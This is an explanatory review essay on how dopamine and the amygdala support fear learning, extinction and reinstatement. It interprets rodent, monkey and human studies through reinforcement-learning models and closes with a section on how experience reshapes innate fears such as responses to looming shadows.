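A single unexpected shock can bring back an extinguished fear, an effect called reinstatement. Patel, Tat and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine Response to Unexpected Aversive Outcomes Drives the Return of Extinguished Fear*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of five mice during this process. The mice received six pairings of a tone and a shock, then 24 tones without shock over two days. A week later they heard six more tones. The next day they received one shock with no tone, and they froze again when they next heard the tone.

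The shock briefly raised dopamine, which then stayed near its starting level. In the session without the shock, dopamine had gradually sunk below that level. In another experiment, with five to seven mice in each group, the researchers excited or silenced the dopamine fibres at the moment of the shock. Exciting the fibres made the mice freeze more at the tone than control mice (p = 0.034), while silencing them made the mice freeze less (p = 0.019).

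Both results are the opposite of what a signed reward error predicts. Dopamine should have dipped at the shock, and an artificial burst should have made the shock count as less bad and reduced the fear that followed. In this part of the accumbens, dopamine seems to respond to surprising or important events, and strengthening that response increases the effect of a painful event.

What the mice learned from the shock is less clear. The tone was absent, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict a change in its value. The mice may have learned to fear the chamber, and that fear would have added to whatever fear of the tone remained. Patel and colleagues also had no group that went through the same test without the shock, so some of the freezing could have returned anyway. The silenced mice received yellow light and the controls blue, so the colour of the light might have contributed to the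 difference between them.

The same laboratory had earlier found that boosting dopamine in the accumbens core when an expected shock did not come impaired extinction. In the 2018 experiment, exciting dopamine neurons at that moment improved it. The results may differ because the 2018 experiment excited the cell bodies of neurons that project to many regions, while the later one increased dopamine only in the core. If so, the effect of a dopamine burst when a shock is omitted depends on where the dopamine is released.

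### Dopamine and fear in people

Researchers can estimate dopamine release in healthy people with positron emission tomography (PET), although they cannot record or silence selected dopamine neurons. *Dopamine and fear memory formation in the human amygdala* (Frick, Björkstrand and colleagues, 2021) combined PET with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers gave 18 people raclopride, a radioactively labelled drug that attaches to D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so the more dopamine the brain releases, the less raclopride attaches.

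After 50 minutes of rest in the scanner, the participants saw two shapes 20 times each over 20 minutes. A mild shock followed one shape 16 times and never followed the other. Raclopride binding fell by 13.4 per cent in the amygdala (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 22.9) and by 5.9 per cent in the striatum (3.4 to 8.4). People with a larger fall in the amygdala also showed a larger difference in skin conductance between the two shapes, with a correlation of 0.60. For the striatum, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

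This is good evidence that dopamine in the human amygdala rises during fear conditioning, and suggestive evidence that people who release more dopamine learn more. A correlation of 0.60 means differences in release account for about 36 per cent of the variation in learning, but the estimate comes from 18 people and a one-sided test, and the correlation's lower confidence limit is 0.27. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the release could also be a result of learning.

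PET is too slow to show whether the dopamine signals an error, because it adds up release over many minutes and cannot separate what is released at the cue, at the shock and when a shock is missing. Dopamine receptors are also scarcer outside the striatum, so some researchers doubt that raclopride can measure dopamine there. Frick and colleagues used part of the frontal cortex as a comparison region and found no significant change, but the confidence interval ran from −160 to +90 per cent, which is too wide to show that the release was confined to the amygdala and striatum.

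Fifteen of the same participants later went through extinction in the scanner. Roy and colleagues found that the number of dopamine receptors available before conditioning did not predict how well these participants learned that the shape was now safe. This was true in the amygdala and in both parts of the striatum they examined. However, the gap in skin conductance between the two shapes did not shrink significantly during extinction, so there was little learning to predict.

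They did find that people with fewer available receptors in the upper striatum sweated more when an expected shock failed to come (r = −0.53, p = 0.043). This result is fragile because it is one of several correlations they tested, and over the first five trials, when a missing shock should be most surprising, the correlation fell to −0.25 and was not significant.

Researchers can use drugs to test dopamine's causal role in people, and so far these drugs have had little effect on extinction. In *Dopaminergic drugs modulate fear extinction-related processes in humans, but effects are mild* (2025), Doubliez, Köster and colleagues taught 146 healthy adults to expect an unpleasant electrical pulse after one of two shapes. The next day, before extinction, each person took a placebo, a drug that increases dopamine's effects (levodopa or bromocriptine) or a drug that blocks them (tiapride or haloperidol).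 Each drug group had 22 to 25 people, and the researchers measured skin conductance and pupil size.

None of the drugs changed the course of extinction on either measure. In the second half of a test on the third day, the pupils of people who had taken bromocriptine widened less than those of the placebo group (p = 0.009). Doubliez and colleagues interpret this as faster extinction of a fear that had partly returned. But the effect did not differ significantly between the shape that had signalled the pulse and the one that had always been safe, so the drug may not have acted on fear of the pulse. Haloperidol also reduced the widening (p = 0.014), although it should have increased it. The researchers attribute this to the drug's side effect of constricting the pupils. Neither drug group differed from the placebo group in skin conductance.

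The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. A pill also changes dopamine signalling throughout the brain for hours, whereas the light in the mouse experiments changed the firing of selected neurons only when a shock was due. If extinction depends on the contrast between a brief burst and the quieter periods around it, raising dopamine continuously might not help. Levodopa has shown more promise when people take it after extinction, perhaps because it helps to store the new memory. In some studies it reduced fear in later tests, but the benefit seemed to depend on how well the person had already learned that the cue was safe.

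## What amygdala neurons signal

Dopamine rises in the amygdala during fear conditioning, but that doesn't show what the amygdala's own neurons do. In reinforcement learning terms, they have four possible roles. They could store the value of a cue, signal the signed prediction error, or signal surprise, the unsigned error that speeds later learning in Pearce and Hall's theory. Or they could only trigger freezing, flight and a racing heart, while other regions do the learning. Each role would produce different experimental results.

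| Job | What recordings should show | What damage should do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing value | Firing at a cue that follows its learned value and changes when its outcome changes | The animal loses learned fears and preferences but keeps inborn ones |
| Reporting signed error | Opposite changes for outcomes better and worse than expected | Old values stay as they were, and new outcomes don't change them |
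| Reporting surprise | More firing for any unexpected outcome | Learning continues but no longer speeds up after a change |
| Triggering responses | Firing whenever the animal freezes or flees, whatever the cause | The animal still learns but doesn't show fear, even of inborn threats |

Neighbouring cells could do different jobs, so evidence for one row of the table is not evidence against the others. Damage is also harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a rat that can't freeze looks like one that has learned nothing. To avoid this problem, experimenters silence the amygdala with a drug during the pairings and test the rat after the drug has worn off. Silencing the lateral nucleus, the part of the basolateral amygdala where most sensory input arrives, during the pairings prevents rats from acquiring a fear, so this nucleus does more than trigger responses. Silencing it later,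 at the test, prevents rats from showing a fear they already have.

### Value while the animal waits

The clearest recordings of neurons signaling value come from two monkeys. In *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006) showed the monkeys new abstract images. After a short gap, a drink followed one image, a puff of air to the face followed another, and nothing followed a third. The monkeys learned to lick a spout before the drink and to close their eyes before the puff. The researchers then swapped the outcomes of the good and bad images without warning. Because the images themselves stayed the same, a neuron's response should have changed only if it depended on an image's value rather than its appearance.

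Of 196 neurons, 100 changed their response: 61 fired more when an image was good, and 39 fired more when it was bad. In one cell, value accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in firing during the gap, and the identity of the image for only 8 per cent. The neurons didn't change their response to the image that predicted nothing, and their firing was not related to licking or blinking.

If the monkeys relied on these neurons, the firing should have changed no later than the behaviour. On average the two changed within about a trial of each other. Some cells changed sooner. One cell's firing had begun to fall 8 trials after the swap, while the monkey's licking declined only after 22. Paton and colleagues infer that monkeys use the whole population, including its slower cells, because monkeys relying only on the faster cells would have learned sooner. In some cases the timing of the neural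 change was only weakly related to the timing of learning. For one monkey, the timing of the change in firing while the image was on the screen explained only 6 per cent of the variation in when the monkey learned.

The air puff excited 34 of the 61 cells that preferred good images, while the drink excited only 23. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, a cell that fires for a drink should come to fire for the image that predicts it. The cells' responses to images can't have come from their responses to the outcomes in this way.

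The recorded firing is closer to an image's current overall value than to the output of the separate threat store in the later version of the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which the old link between cue and shock survives extinction. A cell that held only that link should have kept firing at an image that used to predict a puff. The old link could still persist in connections between cells without affecting how much they fire.

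Animals seem to store which outcome is coming as well as how good it is. *The amygdala* (Fernando, Murray and Milton, 2013) describes an experiment by Corbit and Balleine in which rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar. Separately, the rats learned that one sound preceded pellets and another preceded sugar. When intact rats later heard the sugar sound, they pressed the sugar lever much more and the pellet lever slightly more. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala still pressed more when they heard the sound, but didn't favour the matching lever. Rats with damage to the central amygdala favoured the matching lever but no longer showed the general increase in pressing.

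The basolateral amygdala thus seems necessary for predicting a particular outcome, and the central amygdala for predicting more generally that something good is coming. If so, the single number V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes the central amygdala better than the basolateral amygdala, although researchers usually look for stored value in the basolateral amygdala. The basolateral amygdala may represent a cue's value as one feature of a more detailed prediction.

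### Surprise when the outcome arrives

When an outcome arrives, many amygdala neurons respond to how unexpected it is. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) reviews a 2007 study by Belova and others, from the same laboratory as the image experiment. In that study, monkeys' amygdala neurons fired more to an unexpected drink or air puff than to one the monkey could fully predict. Expectation changed some neurons' responses to both outcomes and other neurons' responses to only one.

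A prediction error also occurs when something expected fails to come, so unexpected drinks and puffs alone can't show whether a neuron signals surprise in general. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a 2010 experiment in which Matthew Roesch and others tested rewards that were worse than expected as well as better. Rats learned that one odour meant a reward in the left of two wells and another meant a reward in the right. At the start of each block of trials, the researchers changed the size or timing of the rewards, making each well better or worse than before. One group of basolateral neurons fired more whether the reward got better or worse. If their firing had reflected a signed reward error, it should have decreased when the reward got worse.

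The extra firing grew over several trials, which resembles associability, the changing learning rate α in the Pearce-Hall rule. But associability should also be high when the cue next appears, before the outcome. Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022) note in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* that the basolateral neurons signalled surprise at the time of the reward, whereas neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, became more active before the events of the next trial. They suggest that the amygdala helps to detect the error and the cingulate then raises attention. In monkeys, rhythmic activity in the two regions synchronises during aversive conditioning, which could be how the amygdala passes on the error.

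Damage to the rat's basolateral amygdala has roughly the effect we would expect from this role. In *Complementary contributions of basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex to value learning*, rats with such damage still learned which option was better, but surprise no longer increased their learning rate. They were slow to take advantage when a highly variable option improved. The impairment might last only two or three sessions, but with 60 trials per session, a rat would make 120 to 180 less profitable choices.

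The same rats reacted too strongly when the variable option got worse. Losing a mechanism that speeds up learning wouldn't by itself cause this, so the basolateral amygdala must also do something else in this task. Esber, Roesch and colleagues (2012), in *Attention-related Pearce-Kay-Hall signals in basolateral amygdala require the midbrain dopaminergic system*, found that the basolateral amygdala's surprise signals depend on dopamine neurons, so it may not compute surprise on its own.

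Surprise may determine whether the basolateral amygdala takes part in learning a fear. *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states*, a 2026 study, blocked NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many forms of learning, in rats that had already learned that one cue led to another. When the second cue followed the first as usual during fear conditioning, learning to fear the first cue required these receptors in the perirhinal cortex, a nearby region involved in recognising things, but not in the basolateral amygdala. When the second cue failed to appear, the reverse was true. The study suggests surprise as a possible explanation, to be tested in further experiments.

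### Shocks that stop teaching

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal should learn nothing new from a shock it already predicts, even though the shock still hurts. In *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010) looked for this effect in rats by recording neurons in the lateral amygdala and in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps to control pain and freezing. Neurons in both regions responded less to a shock when the rat expected it. Silencing the periaqueductal gray weakened the amygdala's responses to shock and impaired fear learning, so the signal that drives this learning seems to reach the amygdala at least partly through the periaqueductal gray.

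A response that shrinks as the shock becomes predictable could be a signed error for pain or a measure of surprise, because both fall to zero. Omitting an expected shock should distinguish them, because only a signed error would drop below its starting level. Researchers have measured blood oxygen and slow electrical rhythms in the basolateral amygdala of mice. As the mice learned, the blood-oxygen response to the shock declined and the response to the cue grew. When the expected shock didn't come, the response fell below its starting level, which fits a signed error for pain.

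This seems to conflict with the finding that some rat neurons fired more when a reward got worse. But both results could be true if neurons that signal surprise are mixed with neurons that signal pain, and the pain response dominates the region's total blood-oxygen signal when the outcome is a shock. Recording the same single neurons when an expected shock is omitted and when expected food is omitted would test this better than measuring the whole region again.

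### A loop through the brainstem

The shock responses could shrink because learned fear weakens them. On this proposal, the feared tone activates the central amygdala, which sends a signal down to the periaqueductal gray. Neurons there weaken the pain signal on its way up to the lateral amygdala, and they weaken it more when the animal fears the tone more.

For example, let T be the animal's fear of the tone, and code a shock as 1, because this loop deals only with pain. Let k be the strength of the feedback. The signal that reaches the lateral amygdala is then

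teaching signal = 1 − kT

and learning stops when it reaches zero, at T = 1/k. With k at 1 the fear stops growing at 1, and with k at 0.5 it stops at 2. Weaker feedback therefore leaves the animal with a stronger fear in the end, however slowly or quickly it learns.

An experiment at the Japanese institute RIKEN supports this. When the researchers used light to silence the pathway from the central amygdala to the periaqueductal gray, predicted shocks again produced large responses in rats' lateral amygdala, and the rats' fear rose above its earlier level. Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain* reports that feedback through this pathway acts very early in the pain pathway, so many regions could receive the corrected signal. Johansen, who led the work, suggests that a failure of the feedback might contribute to post-traumatic stress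 disorder, in which fear builds up over repeated bad experiences, but the rat experiment didn't test this.

The brain's own opioids, relatives of morphine, seem to carry part of the inhibition. In 2006 Gavan McNally and Sindy Cole blocked opioid receptors in the periaqueductal gray of rats and found that Kamin's blocking effect disappeared. The rats learned to fear a cue added to one that already predicted the shock, as expected if the shock had become surprising again. In *Placing prediction into the fear circuit* (2011), McNally, Johansen and Blair argue that a distributed circuit of this kind controls whether fear learning happens and how much.

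The loop could also help explain extinction. If the tone triggers inhibition and no shock follows, the teaching signal falls below zero, to 0 − kT, and the fear should decline. McNally's group had found in 2004 that blocking opioid receptors in the periaqueductal gray impairs extinction, so the drug appears to prevent learning from the absence of an expected shock as well as restoring learning from a predicted one. Pain relief alone wouldn't explain the impairment, because extinction involves no shocks.

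A September 2026 preprint by Bagley, Wang and colleagues, *Enkephalin constrains fear learning via volume transmission to the lateral amygdala*, suggests that opioids also act inside the amygdala. The researchers measured the opioid met-enkephalin during fear conditioning with a sound. Its release moved from the shock to the sound as the animals learned. Most of it came from the border between the amygdala and the striatum, where cells receive strong input about sounds, and spread through the tissue into the lateral amygdala. When the researchers reduced enkephalin in the border zone, the opioid signals disappeared and the animals learned more fear.

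Enkephalin released at the sound is well timed to reduce learning from the shock that follows. Bagley and colleagues also found that it suppresses dopamine release in the lateral amygdala, where dopamine promotes fear learning. But on the earliest trials, enkephalin is released at the shock, before the animal has learned to predict it. Enkephalin could therefore act as a general brake on fear learning, either instead of subtracting what the animal expects or in addition to it. A blocking experiment, which adds a second cue after the animal has learned that the first predicts the shock, would help distinguish these possibilities. If enkephalin signals the prediction, animals without enkephalin should learn to fear the added cue. If it is only a brake, they should learn to fear the first cue faster and then show blocking as usual.

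### What the central amygdala adds

The central amygdala is involved both in triggering fear responses and in learning when to trigger them. Researchers once described it as a relay that turned fear stored in the basolateral amygdala into action, but Ciocchi, Herry and colleagues, in *Encoding of conditioned fear in central amygdala inhibitory circuits*, found that mice need activity in its outer, lateral subdivision to acquire a fear. Output neurons in the medial subdivision drive the fear responses.

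The central amygdala also matters when an outcome is less than the animal predicted. Haney, Calu and colleagues (2010), in *Inactivation of the Central But Not the Basolateral Nucleus of the Amygdala*, used a procedure called overexpectation. Suppose a light and a tone each predict the same food and each have a value of 1. If they are then presented together and followed by the usual amount of food, the prediction is 2, the outcome is 1 and the error is −1. With α at 0.3, both values fall to 0.7, then to 0.58, and eventually to 0.5, even though food has followed every cue. Silencing the central amygdala, but not the basolateral amygdala, disrupted this learning.

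This result limits the role that the basolateral surprise signal can play in learning. The food in an overexpectation trial is worse than predicted, so the surprise should help the animal learn, yet the animals learned without the basolateral amygdala. Perhaps the surprise only changes the speed of learning, and the task gave slow learners enough time to catch up. Damage to the central amygdala also impairs the extra attention that animals normally give to a cue after an expected reward fails to come. This finding led Calu, Roesch and colleagues to record from neurons there in *Neural correlates of variations in event processing during learning* (2010).

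### People in scanners

Human studies mostly use functional MRI, which can't detect the activity of single neurons and has difficulty distinguishing the parts of the almond-sized amygdala. *Differential roles of human striatum and amygdala in associative learning* (Li, Schiller and colleagues, 2011) still found a difference between the two regions. People learned which cue predicted an unpleasant outcome, and the researchers then reversed the cues. Activity in the striatum followed the signed prediction error, while activity in the amygdala followed associability. This agrees with the rat recordings and with the view of Roesch and colleagues that the brain uses both kinds of error.

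In the study of instructed knowledge and shock learning mentioned earlier, one group of people was told when the cues had swapped meaning, while another had to find out for itself. Responses in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, updated as soon as people were told. The amygdala's responses changed only with experience of the shocks, in much the same way in both groups. If amygdala activity reflects fear learning, this might partly explain why knowing that something is harmless often does little to reduce fear of it.

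*The Human Centromedial Amygdala Contributes to Negative Prediction Error Signaling* used tastes instead of shocks. Thirty-eight people fasted for at least four hours and then lay in a scanner while pumps delivered half a millilitre of liquid at a time. In some sessions the liquid was either a sweet drink they had chosen or a neutral one, and in others it was salty water or a neutral liquid. Each sip came with a three-second video of someone drinking and reacting. The sweet or salty liquid followed one coloured cup on the screen 75 per cent of the time and another cup 25 per cent of the time. The cups swapped probabilities soon after a person guessed correctly five times in a row.

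The researchers used the Rescorla-Wagner rule to estimate each person's prediction errors from their guesses. They coded the sweet or salty liquid as 1 and the neutral one as 0, so the error was negative when an expected salty liquid didn't come, even though that outcome was better than the person expected. The left central and medial amygdala became more active when an expected sweet or salty liquid didn't come. The right side responded only when the missing liquid was sweet. Neither side responded significantly to unexpected sweet or salty liquids, and the basolateral amygdala didn't respond significantly to any of these errors.

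None of the proposed roles fits this pattern exactly. A signed reward error should have moved in opposite directions for missing sweet and missing salty drinks, and a surprise signal should also have risen for unexpected drinks. The pattern most closely matches a signal that an expected event didn't happen, which fits the results from rats with a silenced central amygdala. On the left side, however, the direct comparison between negative and positive errors fell short of significance (p = 0.094), so the evidence that this side responds only to missing drinks is weak. The clusters of activity were also tiny, each made up of 11 to 15 cubes of tissue measuring two millimetres per side.

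Other imaging studies divide the amygdala differently. *Differentiable contributions of human amygdalar subregions* (2011) found that the basolateral part contributed more when people learned to gain rewards and the centromedial part more when they learned to avoid bad outcomes. In *Distinct Processing of Aversive Experience in Amygdala Subregions*, shocks activated both parts. The studies used different tasks, outcomes and boundaries between the parts, and I don't expect studies to agree on such fine divisions until all three match.

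### Monkeys and people without an amygdala

Monkeys with damage to the amygdala are typically tame and apparently fearless, and they also learn less well from reward. In one study, rhesus monkeys chose between two images, one of which was more likely to bring a drink. In one version of the task the better image always brought a drink, and in another it did so only most of the time. In both versions, the better image later became the worse one. Monkeys with amygdala damage learned less from rewarded choices in both versions. In monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum, where the dopamine error signal is clearest, learning was impaired only when the rewards were unreliable.

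The monkeys with amygdala damage also chose less consistently, which is a different problem from learning badly. Models of choice usually turn values into probabilities with a formula such as

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

where β sets how closely choices follow values. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2, an animal with β at 5 picks A about 95 per cent of the time. With β at 2 it picks A about 77 per cent of the time, even though it has learned exactly the same values. The damage seems to have reduced both learning and β, so the amygdala may help animals to use values as well as to acquire them.

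S.M., the best-known person without a working amygdala, lost it on both sides to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after one colour. Her skin conductance rose at the horn but never began to rise at the colour, although she could say which colour came before the horn. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory for facts and events, developed the skin response to the colour but couldn't say which colour came before the horn. In reinforcement learning terms, the horn still worked as a punishment for S.M., and she knew what predicted it, but the prediction didn't produce a bodily response.

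Justin Feinstein and colleagues later took her to an exotic pet shop. She had said that she hated snakes, but she held one for several minutes and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones. Neither a haunted house nor horror films frightened her. People probably learn most of their fear of snakes, and almost everyone learns to fear haunted houses, so a failure to learn would explain her behaviour in the shop just as easily as a loss of innate fear would.

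In 2013 the same researchers asked S.M. and two other patients with similar damage to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 people with a healthy amygdala. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for feeling fear or for the bodily signs of panic, and at least one unlearned trigger works without it. Perhaps it handles threats that an animal sees or hears, while the brainstem detects carbon dioxide directly. There were only three patients, and because their damage developed over years, their brains may have adapted in ways that a healthy person's would not.

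*Attention to Stimuli of Learned versus Innate Biological Value* compared attention to the two kinds of stimuli in three monkeys with amygdala damage and three without. Images that had recently signalled a high probability of reward still captured the attention of the monkeys with damage, so the amygdala is evidently not the only place where a learned value can affect behaviour. The monkeys also saw pictures of predators and other monkeys, and the paper concludes that attention to learned value and attention to innate value depend on separate neural systems.

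### Inborn wiring for good and bad

In 2021 Bo Li's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor reported evidence that some amygdala neurons respond to reward or punishment without training. The researchers studied mouse neurons in the basolateral amygdala in which the gene Fezf2 is active, and found that one class responded to unpleasant events and another to rewarding ones. As the mice learned which sounds predicted these events, the neurons began to respond to the sounds, and the mice needed these responses to avoid punishment or seek reward.

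The two classes received input from different regions and sent output to different parts of the ventral striatum, the nucleus accumbens for punishment and the olfactory tubercle for reward. Activating the punishment neurons discouraged whatever the mouse was doing, and activating the reward neurons encouraged it. This arrangement is close to what a designer would build for an animal with a built-in reward function and learned values, with fixed inputs for what is good and bad and adjustable inputs for whatever predicts them.

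The monkey recordings are hard to reconcile with such neat wiring, because the air puff excited more than half of the neurons that preferred good images. Mice and monkeys may differ, or the Fezf2 neurons may be an orderly subset whose pattern is hidden in recordings from unselected cells. Neurons that respond to an air puff without training are evidence of an inborn punishment, but not of an inborn fear. Evidence of an inborn fear would require a stimulus that is harmless in itself, such as a looming shadow, to activate the same neurons on first sight.

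In the preprint *an image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive*, Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026) found that an image's visual features predicted whether it tended to activate monkey amygdala neurons with a positive or a negative preference, without any conditioning in the experiment. Some images might therefore start with a value above or below zero. But adult monkeys have years of visual experience, so the link could also be learned. Testing newly mature animals with a controlled visual history would distinguish between these explanations.

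### Whether this is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning occurs in the amygdala in the sense that cues gain and lose value there, driven by a teaching signal that weakens as the outcome becomes predictable. But the amygdala does not carry out the whole algorithm. The prediction appears to be subtracted partly in the brainstem, dopamine neurons contribute to the surprise signals, and the striatum helps turn values into choices.

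Calling the amygdala a store of values also leaves out that it predicts specific outcomes, such as pellets rather than sugar. The evidence for the teaching signal comes almost entirely from tones, lights and abstract images that experimenters gave a meaning. If a looming shadow activates the central amygdala as a feared tone does, the same loop could adjust an inborn fear, but none of these recordings followed a neuron while an inborn fear faded.

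## How experience changes an innate fear response

Animals have innate fears before any training, whereas the tones and abstract images in the amygdala recordings meant nothing to them until an experimenter paired each stimulus with an outcome. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) describes one view of how experience changes innate fears. These fears start out broad, because an animal that knows nothing about the world is safer avoiding every long, slithering creature than avoiding a single venomous species. As the animal gains experience, extinction makes the fears more specific. On this view, the old fear survives and competes with a newer memory that the stimulus is harmless.

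Much of the evidence that fear survives extinction comes from fears that experimenters created by conditioning. An innate fear might fade differently. The animal might get used to the stimulus, or harmless encounters might erase the inborn tendency itself, so that the fear could not return.

### Hawks, geese and eagles

In 1937 Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen moved flat bird silhouettes over young birds, which were alarmed by hawk-like shapes but not by goose-like ones. Tinbergen later reported that a single silhouette could produce either response, depending on which way it moved. With its short end in front, it looked like a hawk with a short neck and a long tail. With its long end in front, it looked like a goose with a long neck and a short tail. The young birds seemed to have an inborn trigger precise enough to tell the two apart.

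Other researchers could not reproduce the result in chickens in 1955 or in ducklings in 1960. Wolfgang Schleidt, who tried the experiment himself, proposed a simpler explanation in 1961, called selective habituation. A young bird at first fears many things that pass overhead, then gets used to the ones it sees often. Where geese fly over every day and hawks are rare, the bird ends up afraid only of hawks. On this account, the fear is innate and experience narrows it. A bird raised under many hawks and few geese should therefore be more afraid of geese.

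*The hawk/goose story*, a history of these experiments, treats them as a model of selective habituation and relates them to exposure therapy for human phobias. Selective habituation may not be the whole explanation, because a later study found that the heart rates of inexperienced chicks varied more under a hawk shape than under a goose shape. This is weak evidence of an inborn trigger, because the chicks showed no obvious fear. They may still start with a slight bias.

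Wild monkeys also seem to start with broad categories. *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) reports that vervet monkeys give different calls for different predators. When researchers played recordings of the calls with no predator nearby, the monkeys ran into trees at the leopard call, looked up at the eagle call and looked down at the snake call. Adults call mainly at leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Infants give the leopard call for various mammals, the eagle call for many birds and the snake call for various snakelike objects. Their calls become more accurate with age and experience.

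According to The Open University's *Vocal communication*, the infants mistakenly call at a range of birds, including birds of prey, but they call more at those that resemble martial eagles in size or wing pattern, such as crowned eagles. The response therefore seems to be weaker for birds that look less like a martial eagle. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* found a similar change in sooty mangabeys, another African monkey: juveniles called at a significantly wider range of species than adults did, and their calling became more selective over the first four years of life.

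These observations show that the calls become more selective, but not why. Young monkeys could get used to harmless birds, as Schleidt proposed for the silhouettes. They could also learn from how adults react to their calls, which would be closer to reinforcement learning. Growth might matter too, since a bird too small to carry off an adult could still be dangerous to an infant. A monkey that no longer calls at a vulture may still be wary of it.

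### Two models with the same learning curve

Even in a laboratory, watching a fear decline doesn't show what has happened to it. Two simple models, made up for illustration, show why.

In model A, an innate fear is a starting value, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A shadow overhead has a value of −0.8 before the animal has ever seen one, and the size of this negative number is the strength of the fear. Each time a shadow passes and no harm follows, the outcome r is 0. With a learning rate α of 0.3, the value moves three tenths of the way to zero each time, first to −0.56 and then to −0.39. After enough harmless shadows, almost none of the fear is left anywhere in the animal.

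In model B, the animal has an innate drive to flee with a strength of 0.8, which experience never changes. The animal learns an inhibition, I, that suppresses this drive in the place where the harmless shadows appeared. The strength of the fear is 0.8 − I, and each harmless shadow increases I by three tenths of the current fear strength. This is the earlier model with separate links for threat and safety, except that the threat link is inborn.

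| Harmless shadows so far | Value in A | Fear in A | Inhibition in B | Fear in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 4, then tested in a new place | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.80 |

Models A and B match at every step of training and differ only when the animal moves to a different place. In A its fear stays reduced, while in B the full fear returns because the inhibition is tied to the place where training happened.

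Either model can also produce Schleidt's result. A young bird that started with a fear of 0.8 for both geese and hawks, then saw ten harmless geese and one harmless hawk, would have a fear of about 0.02 for geese and 0.56 for hawks.

Neither model can be used to tell whether the learning is reinforcement learning. The numbers would be the same whether the animal had expected harm and found none, or its response had weakened through repetition alone.

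### The looming shadow

Most of the evidence comes from mice shown a dark disc that expands on a screen above them, like a bird of prey diving. According to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019), the retina connects directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects threats, and the superior colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal gray, which starts the escape. A mouse with no shelter within reach usually freezes instead.

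In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) first made sure that the fear was strong. Mice that had lived alone for two to seven days fled to a shelter in 125 of 132 trials, compared with only 26 of 45 for mice that had lived in a large group for at least a month. An innate fear response can therefore vary greatly in strength without any experience of the threat itself, so a single starting value of −0.8 is a simplification.

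The researchers then put mice that had lived alone behind a partition that kept them from the shelter, and showed them 24 looming discs over 16 minutes, faint at first and gradually easier to see. They then removed the partition and tested 59 mice with discs at full contrast. The mice stayed where they were in 171 of 177 trials. Four mice tested two weeks later didn't flee in any of 12 trials.

The trained mice still retreated from a live cricket about as often as untrained mice did, and they fled from a loud noise in 11 of 12 trials. Lenzi and colleagues concluded that the mice had learned about the looming disc and not about the place. These tests do show that the mice had not come to treat the place as safe from everything. But the mice might have learned that the disc is harmless in that place, so the tests don't show how they would have responded to it elsewhere. The experiment therefore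 can't distinguish between models A and B.

A further test counts against simple habituation. Six mice saw three full-contrast discs less than 12 minutes before the training and fled from all of them. These mice had seen more discs in total than mice without this earlier test, so habituation should have made them flee less. Instead, they fled in 13 of 18 trials after training, compared with 1 of 30 for the others. The discs' high contrast alone doesn't explain this, because eight mice that saw only full-contrast discs from behind the partition also learned not to flee. Something about having just fled seems to have prevented the learning.

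Reinforcement learning offers one explanation. If the disc has a value of −0.8 and the mouse reaches the shelter unharmed, the outcome is 0 and the prediction error is +0.8. The mouse could credit this error to running, just as a rat credits jumping the barrier with preventing a shock. It never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed.

But if the mice had learned that running helps, the effect should last, and it had largely faded in mice that had fled a day before training. Those mice fled in only 4 of 18 trials after training. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that fleeing may leave the escape circuit more excitable for a while. This fits the timing better, and it is compatible with habituation, because researchers have long known that a strong stimulus can temporarily increase an animal's responses while repetition reduces them.

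### Moving the mouse to a new place

Two later experiments tested whether the fear returns in a new place, and they gave opposite answers.

Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, repeatedly showed mice looming discs on six consecutive days in an arena with no shelter. Afterwards the mice neither froze nor sheltered significantly more when a disc appeared, while mice that had spent the same time under a blank screen still did both. The researchers then tested trained mice in a different room, in an arena with a new shape, floor, smell and wall pattern. Freezing and sheltering stayed as low as in the familiar arena, as model A predicts.

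The fear also did not return after three weeks or after a foot shock without the disc, although extinguished fear commonly returns in both cases.

In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) showed mice a small disc that crossed the screen in four seconds, like a bird of prey cruising overhead. Mice usually freeze when they see it. The researchers trained mice by showing them the disc 130 times in about nine minutes against a background that gradually brightened, making the disc stand out more. Untrained mice froze in 92.5 per cent of test trials on average, compared with 30.1 per cent for trained mice. A separate group of trained mice, tested a week later, still froze much less than untrained mice.

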